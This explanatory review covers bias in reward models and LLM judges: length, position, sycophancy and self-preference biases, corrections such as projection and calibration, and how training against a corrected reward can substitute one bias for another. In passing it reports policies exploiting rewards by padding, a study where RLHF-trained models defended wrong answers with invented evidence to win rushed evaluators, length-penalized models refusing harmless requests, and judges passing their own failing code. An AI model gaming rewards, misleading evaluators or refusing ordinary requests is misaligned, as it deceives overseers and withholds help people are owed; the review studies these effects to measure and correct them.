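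Reward models score an answer differently depending on where the correct option appears in the question's list. The projection clearly reduced this position bias in some models but barely reduced it in others. In a related experiment with stated confidence levels, the best strength $\alpha$ also varied by model. Full removal raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength removal did not harm Skywork-Llama-8B. The method may therefore still need tuning for each model.

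### Does the edit carry over to other tasks?

Fein and colleagues applied the length direction derived from school mathematics to RewardBench2, a broad benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. For DeBERTa, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so the direction captures something general about length. But DeBERTa doesn't work as a judge on this benchmark, since it picks the best of four answers only 26.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

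For the newer models, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.47 before the projection, which raised it by 0.01 to 0.07. Fein and colleagues expected this increase because the correction removes a penalty on long answers. Like Skywork-Llama-8B, the other three models penalise padding in mathematics but favour longer answers overall. The two findings are compatible if longer answers on the benchmark tend to be better, but nobody has separated the effects of quality and length there.

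Mean accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no meaningful loss because the drop is statistically within five points, a margin they took from the spread among the leaderboard's top five models. This margin is generous, since a correction could move the best model to fifth place and still meet it. The actual losses were small, and the largest were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

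Best-of-N selection is closer to how developers use reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. For the open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new direction instead of reusing the mathematics one, because the choice of examples matters more in such settings. They built it from 293 prompts by contrasting the two longest answers to each prompt with the two shortest, and tested it on the remaining 512.

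| Average over five reward models | No correction | Post-hoc calibration | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, correlation with length within a prompt | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate against no correction | 50% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Mathematics, correlation with length within a question | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics, accuracy of the chosen answer | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

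The correlations are averages of absolute values. The projection does better than calibration in every row, mainly because calibration removes only the trend across prompts. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, calibration raised the correlation on the mathematics questions from almost zero to 0.15, and accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The benefit is much smaller when compared with no correction. DeBERTa accounts for the whole gain in mathematics, rising from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models moved by 0.2 points or less. Their scores hardly depended on length among ordinary solutions to the same question, so there was little to correct. The strong penalty on padded solutions appears when someone pads them deliberately, and is much weaker among answers that a model writes unprompted.

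On AlpacaEval, the projection helped four reward models but hurt AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose corrected choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with its uncorrected ones, even though its correlation with length moved closer to zero. The new direction may have caused this, because the projection removes whatever differs on average between the long and short answers. In the mathematics examples, the two versions had the same final answer, but the longest and shortest of 64 free-form answers can also differ in quality, so the projection may have removed some information about quality along with length.

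### Why agreement with the user is harder to remove

The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question. On questions a reward model answered correctly without the suggestion, it gave the highest score to the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. They then built a direction from answers that agree with the user and answers that don't, and projected it out.

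| Reward model and questions | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, mixed tasks | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, mixed tasks | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, exam questions | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, mathematics | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

The last column covers questions that the reward model gets wrong on its own, where a correct hint from the user helps. The projection removes a large part or most of that benefit in every row, and in the last row it also increases agreement with mistakes.

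To see why, Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that distinguished long answers from short ones scored between 0.84 and 1.00. The activations encode agreement with the user in much the same way whether or not the user is right, so removing that signal removes both kinds of agreement.

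Length is also easier to isolate than agreement because padding a solution doesn't change whether it is correct, so a designer can show the model examples that differ only in length. Agreement is harmful only when the user is wrong, and identifying those cases requires knowing the right answer. A direction that marked only the harmful cases would therefore have to detect wrong answers, which the reward model was already supposed to do.

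Fein and colleagues also include sensitivity to particular models' writing styles among these resistant biases. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that was unusually typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This could favour that model's answers, much as self-preference does. The evidence that this bias can't be projected out is weaker, because removing one direction lowered a classifier's scores for detecting style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, which is near chance and similar to the drop for length.

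## What happens when a model is trained against a corrected reward?

Most of the tests so far apply a correction to existing answers. In training, the policy writes new answers in response to the corrected reward, and these may be quite different from those in the test set. Lamparth and colleagues study the problems this can cause, mainly bias substitution, in which a correction removes one bias from the reward and training makes another one worse.

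### How training changes the answers

Developers usually train the policy to increase its reward but penalize it for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the best policy under this trade-off gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers have some unusual feature, and the reward model scores them 4 points higher than the rest. With $\beta = 1$, they make up 36% of the trained policy's answers. A test set of 500 answers from the starting model would contain about five of them. If the reward model is wrong about these answers, its accuracy on the test set hardly suffers, but the error affects a third of what the trained policy writes.

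The formula also shows that the size of the scores matters, not just their order. Halving every score would reduce the unusual answers to 7% of the trained policy's output, but the reward model's ranking accuracy would stay the same because it would still rank every pair of answers the same way. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, and this alone can change the result of training.

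### Removing one feature from the reward

To analyse many corrections at once, Lamparth and colleagues use a simple model of them. The designer has a fixed set of scored answers, the audit set, and a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ such as length and expressed confidence. A linear regression on the audit set splits the reward into a part for each feature and a remainder:

$$r = g_1\phi_1 + g_2\phi_2 + \dots + r_\perp$$

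The correction subtracts the part for the unwanted feature, here length:

$$r' = r - g_1\phi_1$$

If the designer repeats the regression on the audit set, the coefficient for length is now exactly zero and the other coefficients are unchanged. The correction therefore passes this check by construction. A fixed length penalty has the same form, except that the designer picks the coefficient.

Lamparth and colleagues measure the correction's effect by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality rose or fell and whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it adds nothing to quality when the other features are held constant.

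| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A numerical example shows how substitution happens. Only accuracy matters, but the reward model gives one point per unit of length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because hedging takes words, and of 0.3 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. If the features are normally distributed and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy's average for a feature is the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, including 1 for itself if it is rewarded.

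| Reward | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Length removed | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The reward for confidence is one point per unit in both rows. In the first row, the reward for length also kept confidence lower, because longer answers hedge more. Removing the length reward doubles confidence. It also reduces accuracy, because longer answers were somewhat more accurate.

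Part of that fall occurs because the corrected scores are less spread out. Suppose the three features are uncorrelated in the audit set. Removing the length term then reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1.73 to 1.41, so training moves the policy less. Lamparth and colleagues recommend rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread. In the example, this raises accuracy from 1.0 to 1.22, still below 1.3, and confidence rises further, also to 1.22.

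### Why no score on a fixed set can tell the outcomes apart

According to the impossibility theorem in the same paper, no score computed on the audit set can in general distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the designer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof changes only the starting model and keeps the audit set, the reward, the correction and the definition of quality fixed. The table adapts the proof to the example above and leaves out the rescaling.

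| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each score on the audit set is the same in all four rows because its inputs don't change. The outcome differs because it depends on how the starting model's answers vary. Adding questions or features to the audit set doesn't help, and neither does correcting several features at once if the designer still checks the result only on that set.

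In the published proof, the two spurious features are positively correlated, so the second falls when the correction removes the first. The definition of substitution counts a change in either direction. A length correction that improved accuracy and also made the policy less overconfident would therefore count as a contaminated success, which seems too harsh.

The theorem also assumes that the audit set differs from the starting model's own answers. A designer who audits answers sampled from the starting model and knows $\beta$ can use the formula for the trained policy to reweight those answers and predict what training will do. But this prediction is unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model almost never writes, like the 1% in the earlier example.

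RewardBench and most other reward model benchmarks are audit sets in this sense. They can still be useful, because their scores may predict success fairly well even though they can't prove it. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and then optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policy's results was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A better benchmark score therefore usually means a better policy, but reward models with similar scores led to quite different policies.

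### What would be enough

A matching theorem shows that the designer can identify the outcome by sampling answers from both trained policies and measuring their true quality and every spurious feature on the list. This is true almost by definition, since these quantities define the outcomes, but it is useful for deciding what to measure. The test also works for DPO, because it needs only the two trained policies, not an explicit reward.

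It still relies on a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features, and a designer rarely has either. A clean result shows only that no feature on the list changed.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend the following for anyone who proposes a correction:

- Use the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families.
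- Report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.
- Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction.

The last test separates two causes of overcorrection. If removing half of the length term improves quality and removing all of it doesn't, the full correction is too strong. If every weaker version also reduces quality, the correction is removing something useful. In the last row of the table above, removing half of the length term lowers accuracy by 0.25, and removing any other amount doesn't help either.

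### A length penalty in a real training run

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models from the previous section. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt (four here) and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting, for 600 steps each.

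They then gave each policy 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked for a short answer and the probability that the answer was right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
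| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. At 8 points, the changes in the last three rows are all statistically significant. Results varied a lot across the four seeds, though, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. A calibration curve like those described earlier could lower the stated confidence, but it couldn't restore the lost accuracy or improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

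Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They attribute it to reward models favouring confident answers and a length penalty discouraging hedging, which takes words. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence, and it is unclear why rewarding confident wording would lower accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or whether the penalized policies refused more questions.

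The size of the penalty matters too. Without one, training lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the researchers capped them at 256. A penalty of 4 points was enough to bring the average length slightly below its starting value, and the harm it caused was at or near the limit of what four seeds can detect. The damage was clear at 8 points, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. A hand-designed penalty that is too strong for a weak bias could produce the same pattern, and a coefficient fitted to this reward model might have been smaller.

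This result comes from one three-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded the trivia answers. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, provide some further support. They trained three other language models with a length penalty, but win rates still declined late in training, and the models had begun to refuse harmless requests. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but didn't measure whether the penalty had made them more common.

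The experiment shows that a designer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the penalty. MMLU answers are single letters, so they can't reveal a problem with answers that a model has to write out.

### Two published corrections under selection

The best-of-N comparison of post-hoc calibration and the projection method in the previous section comes from the same paper. Its averages do not show how the effect of calibration differs between tasks. The table shows the correlation between score and length among the 64 answers to the same prompt, before and after calibration. In the last column, 50% means the corrected choices were as good as the uncorrected ones.

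| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | Mathematics correlation | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.02 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | −0.01 → 0.13 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 51.2% |

Calibration made the four newer reward models favor shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones in mathematics. When all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the correlation between reward and length almost disappeared, so calibration passed the usual check. The effect on quality was small. After calibration, two reward models chose significantly worse AlpacaEval answers and two chose significantly better ones.

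Lamparth and colleagues present this as evidence for the gap between the audit set and the answers that optimization favours. But they did no training, and they fitted and tested each correction on answers from the same small model. The difference between trends across and within prompts, described earlier, explains the result, and a designer could have found that difference on a fixed set by measuring the right correlation. This mistake is more ordinary than the one in the theorem and easier to avoid. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so the two losses could be either overcorrection or substitution.

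### Shorter answers that take the user's side

Substitution requires features that vary together. To check whether length and sycophancy do, Lamparth and colleagues used an existing dataset of language model replies to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, which left 14,375 replies from eight models. A language model judge had labelled whether each reply endorsed what the poster did.

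Endorsing replies were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 109 to 140) after adjusting for the model and the post. It may take more words to tell people they were wrong. A length penalty could then favour flattery without anyone intending it. Reply length had no reliable link to whether the model sided with the post's author in a separate one-word verdict on the same post.

These are correlations in finished answers, and nobody trained a model on them. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO runs, but the test there was different. It counted how often a policy abandoned a right answer when the user questioned it, and the starting model already did this 65% of the time. The direction of the link may also depend on the kind of length. The paper cites work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a policy trained to exploit either wordiness or sycophancy became worse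 on both.

### What published methods measured

The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference training, including several described earlier, and found that none of the papers presenting them reported enough to rule out substitution.

Five methods reduced quality in at least one setting, though for two of them, post-hoc calibration and the projection method, the evidence comes from the new best-of-N tests. A third, length balancing, changes the training data so that the preferred answer isn't usually the longer one. On one dataset, it lowered a reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. In a later test by Bu and colleagues (2025), a policy trained with length balancing won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, and its answers shrank from 198 tokens to 125.

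Twelve more methods, including ODIN, FiMi-RM and the independence penalty from Wang and colleagues, improved the trained policy or the selected answers, but their papers didn't report enough about other features. The papers on the remaining thirteen methods didn't isolate the effect on quality. No paper in the review measured the trained policy's expressed confidence.

The twelve may well have worked, even though the measurement is missing. The review supports the claim that researchers rarely look for substitution, but it doesn't establish how often substitution happens. Neither does the theorem, which only proves that bad cases exist. Estimating the frequency would require runs like the GRPO experiment for many corrections, reward models and policies.

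### Do human labels avoid the problem?

The impossibility theorem holds even when the designer knows the true quality of every audit answer. Human labels provide less information than that, so good agreement with people on a calibration set can't certify a correction either.

Human labels can still produce a better correction. In the numerical example, removing length left the reward for confidence in place. A correction fitted to accuracy labels would remove the rewards for both length and confidence, because neither feature helps predict accuracy in the audit set. If the corrected scores were rescaled to their original spread, the trained policy's accuracy would be 1.73, compared with 1.3 for the original reward and 1.22 with only length removed.

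The effect of training a model against a corrected reward depends on what people reward. According to research that Lamparth and colleagues review, annotators tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty, miss more factual errors in assertive text, and favour answers that match a user's beliefs. A correction fitted to these annotators' labels would keep part of the reward for confidence and sycophancy.

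The labels also have to cover the answers that training will produce. The guarantee for CaLLM, the multicalibration method described earlier, is weaker for rarer groups, and training can make a rare group common. In the opening example, a calibration set of 500 answers would contain about five of the kind that later makes up a third of the output.

The sign of a fitted correction can depend on the audit set. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward had both a linear and a squared length term. When the audit answers averaged 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimated length coefficient changed from 1.0 to −1.4. The correction based on 1.0 subtracted a reward for length and led to harmful substitution, while the one based on −1.4 added a reward for length and led to contaminated success.

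### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

The natural response is to label answers from the current policy and update the reward model or its correction during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends repeated data collection for policies that begin to write unusual answers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure as a loop:

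1. Sample answers from the current policy.
2. Collect preferences between them.
3. Update the reward model, then the policy, and start again.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to the first policy's answers generally becomes a poor guide as the policy changes, even with unlimited labels for those answers. This happens because the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, so its best fit depends on which answers it has to fit.

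Suppose quality is $6\ell - \ell^2$, where $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words, so the ideal answer has 300 words. A straight line fitted to answers of around 100 words rises by 4 points per extra hundred words. If training then pushes the policy to around 500 words, each extra hundred words lowers quality by about 4 points, but the fitted line still adds 4. Even a million more labels for 100-word answers would not change this, but refitting the line to a modest number of labels for answers of around 500 words would reverse its slope. A length correction has the same problem, because it is usually a simple curve too.

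The GRPO runs don't show how much this would help, because the reward model and the penalty stayed fixed throughout. Two results from earlier sections suggest that it would help but might not be enough. Li's comparison of coding agents was much less accurate when it used error rates from an older version, so fresh labels are worth having. But in *Unlocking the Critic*, refitting the length correction on newly checked solutions removed only part of the bias. Both studies used automatic checks of correctness, which are cheaper than human labels and harder to exploit.

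The policy can also learn to exploit the people who label its answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite another 2025 study, in which training on human feedback taught models to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Evaluators under time pressure approved of the answers more, but correctness barely changed. The same evaluators would reward these answers again, so relabelling needs people with enough time and expertise to catch the mistakes.

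## When is a preference for longer or better formatted answers a bias?

The definition of length bias doesn't specify how much preference for longer answers is warranted, so a designer has to decide. The corrections described so far reflect four different choices, and each would adjust the same judge by a different amount.

### Four targets for one judge

Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 75 of 100 pairs, while ordinary users pick it in 60 of the same pairs and experts in 52.

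The simplest target is for scores to have no average relation to length, as in post-hoc calibration. The longer answer should then win 50 of every 100 pairs, and the designer needs no labels.

A length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate how the judge would decide if both answers were the same length. The 100 verdicts don't show this. If a researcher trimmed the longer answers to match the shorter ones, the judge might pick the trimmed answers in 54 pairs. If the researcher padded the shorter answers instead, the longer ones might still win 62, because they would keep all their facts. Both results compare answers of equal length, so the researcher also has to choose which length to use.

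The conditional penalty and the offsets in *Unlocking the Critic* aim to remove any effect of length that remains after accounting for correctness. Suppose that in 100 pairs of answers, only the longer answer is correct in 30, only the shorter one is correct in 20, and the two are equally right or wrong in the other 50. A judge that always picks the correct answer and otherwise ignores length would pick the longer one in 30 + 25 = 55 pairs. This target requires an answer key, and it gives a well-explained correct answer no more credit than a correct answer with no explanation.

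Human-calibrated corrections try to match the rate at which people prefer longer answers, which is 60% or 52% depending on which people are sampled. Matching this rate is weak evidence that a judge or reward model prefers the same answers as people, because two raters who each pick the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs may agree on as few as 20.

| Target | Longer answer should win | What the designer still needs |
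|---|---|---|
| No average relation with length | 50 | Evidence that longer answers are no better on average |
| Verdict at equal length | 54 or 62 | Answers of matched length, and a choice of length |
| No effect once correctness is fixed | 55 | The correctness of every answer |
| People's rate | 60 or 52 | Labels, and a choice of people |

The judge's excess over the target ranges from 13 to 25 pairs. Real studies often lack the information that would settle the question. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight, after adjusting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unknown how much of that advantage the longer answers deserved.

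### Length and the amount of information

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the justified part of a preference for longer answers from the rest. They assumed that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They estimated it with conditional entropy, which measures how much the text adds beyond the instruction.

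One experiment varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the answers and judged them against its own ordinary answers, so a 50% win rate means no difference. Illogical, inconsistent or toxic answers won much less than half the time. So did an ordinary answer pasted three times, which is three times as long but contains nothing new. Another experiment asked for concise or detailed answers. Concise answers won 16% of the time and detailed ones won 66%, and the detailed answers also had more information mass.

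The judge therefore didn't reward length itself, and it didn't always reward more information. Answers of 800 to 1,000 words had more measured information than answers of 600 to 800 words, but they won 67% of comparisons with the usual reference answers, while the shorter ones won 71%.

Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to compare answers of similar length. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words, and the judge compares each answer with the reference in the same range. Twenty-five people who work in technology or research judged the same comparisons. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's win rates in percent under three different instructions.

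| Instruction | People, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

With matched lengths, the judge and the people differ by about one point. The length-controlled win rate is meant to leave out the effect of length, and it is within 2 to 10 points of people's verdicts at matched length. Hu and colleagues conclude that the rate is unreliable because it is up to 24 points away from the verdicts in the first column, but those come from people comparing answers of unequal length. Their criticism does hold for concise answers by two other models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, whose length-controlled rates are about 20 points too high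 against either set of verdicts. A model told to be brief writes few long answers, so the regression has little data for estimating the effect of length.

One weakness of AdapAlpaca is that it never penalizes a model for choosing a bad length. The judge rates the shortest references far below the usual ones, so a model that answers too briefly is compared with a weaker answer. A rambling 900-word answer is compared only with references of 800 to 1,000 words, which did slightly worse than those of 600 to 800.

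Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to test how much of the benefit of DPO comes from longer answers. For three sizes of the model TÜLU 2, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points against the usual references and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against references of matched length. Between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained, so a correction that treated the whole gain as length bias would have been wrong.

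### Should any reward for length remain?

A judge that picks longer and shorter answers equally often will make mistakes if longer answers are better more often than shorter ones. If the longer answer is better in 55 of 100 hypothetical pairs, a judge that picks it in only 50 must be wrong in at least five.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, make this objection about Compar:IA, a French government site where people vote between two anonymous models. They adjusted 127,000 votes for formatting, length and language. An increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 8% for length, 11% for bold text and 17% for varied vocabulary. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing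 both rankings. Varied vocabulary illustrates the difficulty, since it may be a surface feature or simply good writing.

A policy will exploit any reward for length, even one that was initially accurate. Suppose that in existing answers, quality rises by 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, because better answers contain more facts. A reward of 0.2 points per 100 words is then right on average. During training, though, the policy can earn the same reward more easily by adding words without facts. Once it does, length no longer predicts quality, and the reward is no longer justified.

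A small preference for longer answers in the labels may be enough to start this. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another set of human preferences. They also cite research in which training greatly amplified a slight preference for length. However, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no such preference in its feedback data, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest one.

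Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses. A leaderboard can keep the part of the length effect that readers endorse if the answers it compares were not written to please the judge. A training reward should probably keep less of it, although the damage from the strong length penalty in the previous section shows that a designer can remove too much. Where a program can check correctness, the third target avoids much of the conflict, because the policy then gains from being right and not from the length that tends to accompany correct answers.

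### When is a judge right to prefer its own answers?

Self-preference raises the same problem, because a judge that picks its own answer 80% of the time is unbiased if that answer is better 80% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained that self-preference bias is hard to test for because researchers can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

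Questions with known answers offer a way around this. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics solution, that solution was correct 97% of the time. The figure was 95% for the largest Llama model, and between 81% and 89% for both models on the other two subjects.

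But when Qwen's own solution was wrong and the other one was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. The two results are compatible. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 90 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all of those and in 8 of the other 10. Then 90 of its 98 picks of its own answer are correct, but it is wrong in 80% of the pairs where the other answer is the correct one. A correction that lowered its preference for its own answers in all pairs would mostly remove correct verdicts.

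Even the 86% isn't all self-preference, since a judge that can't solve a problem may not recognise the right solution from anyone. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by substituting other models' bad answers for the judge's own. In their reproduction, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong mathematics solutions an average probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong solutions, though that comparison used only 20 problems. On the general knowledge questions the difference was 19 points, and for Llama-3.3-70B it was 23. On news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than those of other models.

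Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this test with a stricter measure and got inconsistent results. Some Qwen models showed more self-preference when they reasoned first.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that code can check. In one experiment, judges had to say whether a program passed a unit test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say that a failing program had passed when GPT-5 had written it as when an unrelated model had. Since 97% of all GPT-5's verdicts were correct, this ratio probably compares an uncommon error with a very rare one. On simple formatting instructions, such as a ban on commas, only two of twelve judges showed a statistically significant preference for their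 own answers.

The factor of 20 may partly arise because a model that misreads a task when it writes a program may misread it in the same way when it judges the program. Pombal and colleagues controlled for task difficulty and judge quality, but neither control rules this out. A better test would have GPT-5 judge another model's program that contains the same mistake.

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers compare a judge with other judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own medical answers 2.94 places higher than outside judges ranked them, the largest gap among eight judges. This could happen even if the source of an answer had no effect on its rank, because a model that writes what it rates as good medical advice, and ranks all answers by the same standard, will rank its own higher. That is a mistake only if the other judges' standard is better,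 and their agreement with each other doesn't prove that it is.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026) had judges score selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not reveal the source. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. When the researchers matched the selections for quality and added labels, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of the real source. This effect of the labels is clearly a bias, and hiding them removes it. In the medical study, hiding the models' names made almost no difference, which suggests that style or shared standards matter more in written answers.

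### Whose judgement do human labels carry?

Human labels don't necessarily settle these questions, because people have preferences of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with those of four reward models and three judges on answers with controlled edits. A language model rewrote an answer to increase one feature, such as length, then rewrote the result to reduce it. Comparing the two rewrites mostly cancelled out the side effects of rewriting. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature.

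In pairs where the edits were meant to add words and nothing else, the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people only 33.7%. In ordinary votes, people lean towards longer answers. They may like long answers for their content and dislike padding, although the voters and questions also differed. If so, the rate at which people choose longer answers in ordinary votes is the wrong target for how often a reward model should choose padded ones.

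With lists, by contrast, the reward models chose the more structured version in almost 90% of pairs, about as often as people did. That is far above the 57% preference for markdown in Soumik's small check. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the version with the extra feature always lost. This brought the models closer to people on length, jargon and vagueness, but disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. Neither increase is statistically significant. The designers had decided in advance that both features were biases, although on average these reward models hadn't favoured either one more than people did.

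The published agreement rate implies that all three voters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs, which is roughly what random votes would produce. The overall rate of 33.7% is therefore more informative than the majority verdict on any single pair. The voters were paid participants in the United States and Britain, except that three of the researchers labelled the vagueness pairs.

Other studies found that people reward features besides accuracy:

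- Confidence: *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred more assertive answers, and that their overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency.
- Agreement: in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.
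- Presentation: in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people agreed equally often with annotations by a person and by an AI, but preferred the AI's for their style and structure.

People don't necessarily endorse the preferences their votes show. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they want from AI. It also cites evidence that answers that agree with the user can win votes without being more truthful. A correction fitted to votes will reproduce the preferences in those votes, even when the voters say they want something else.

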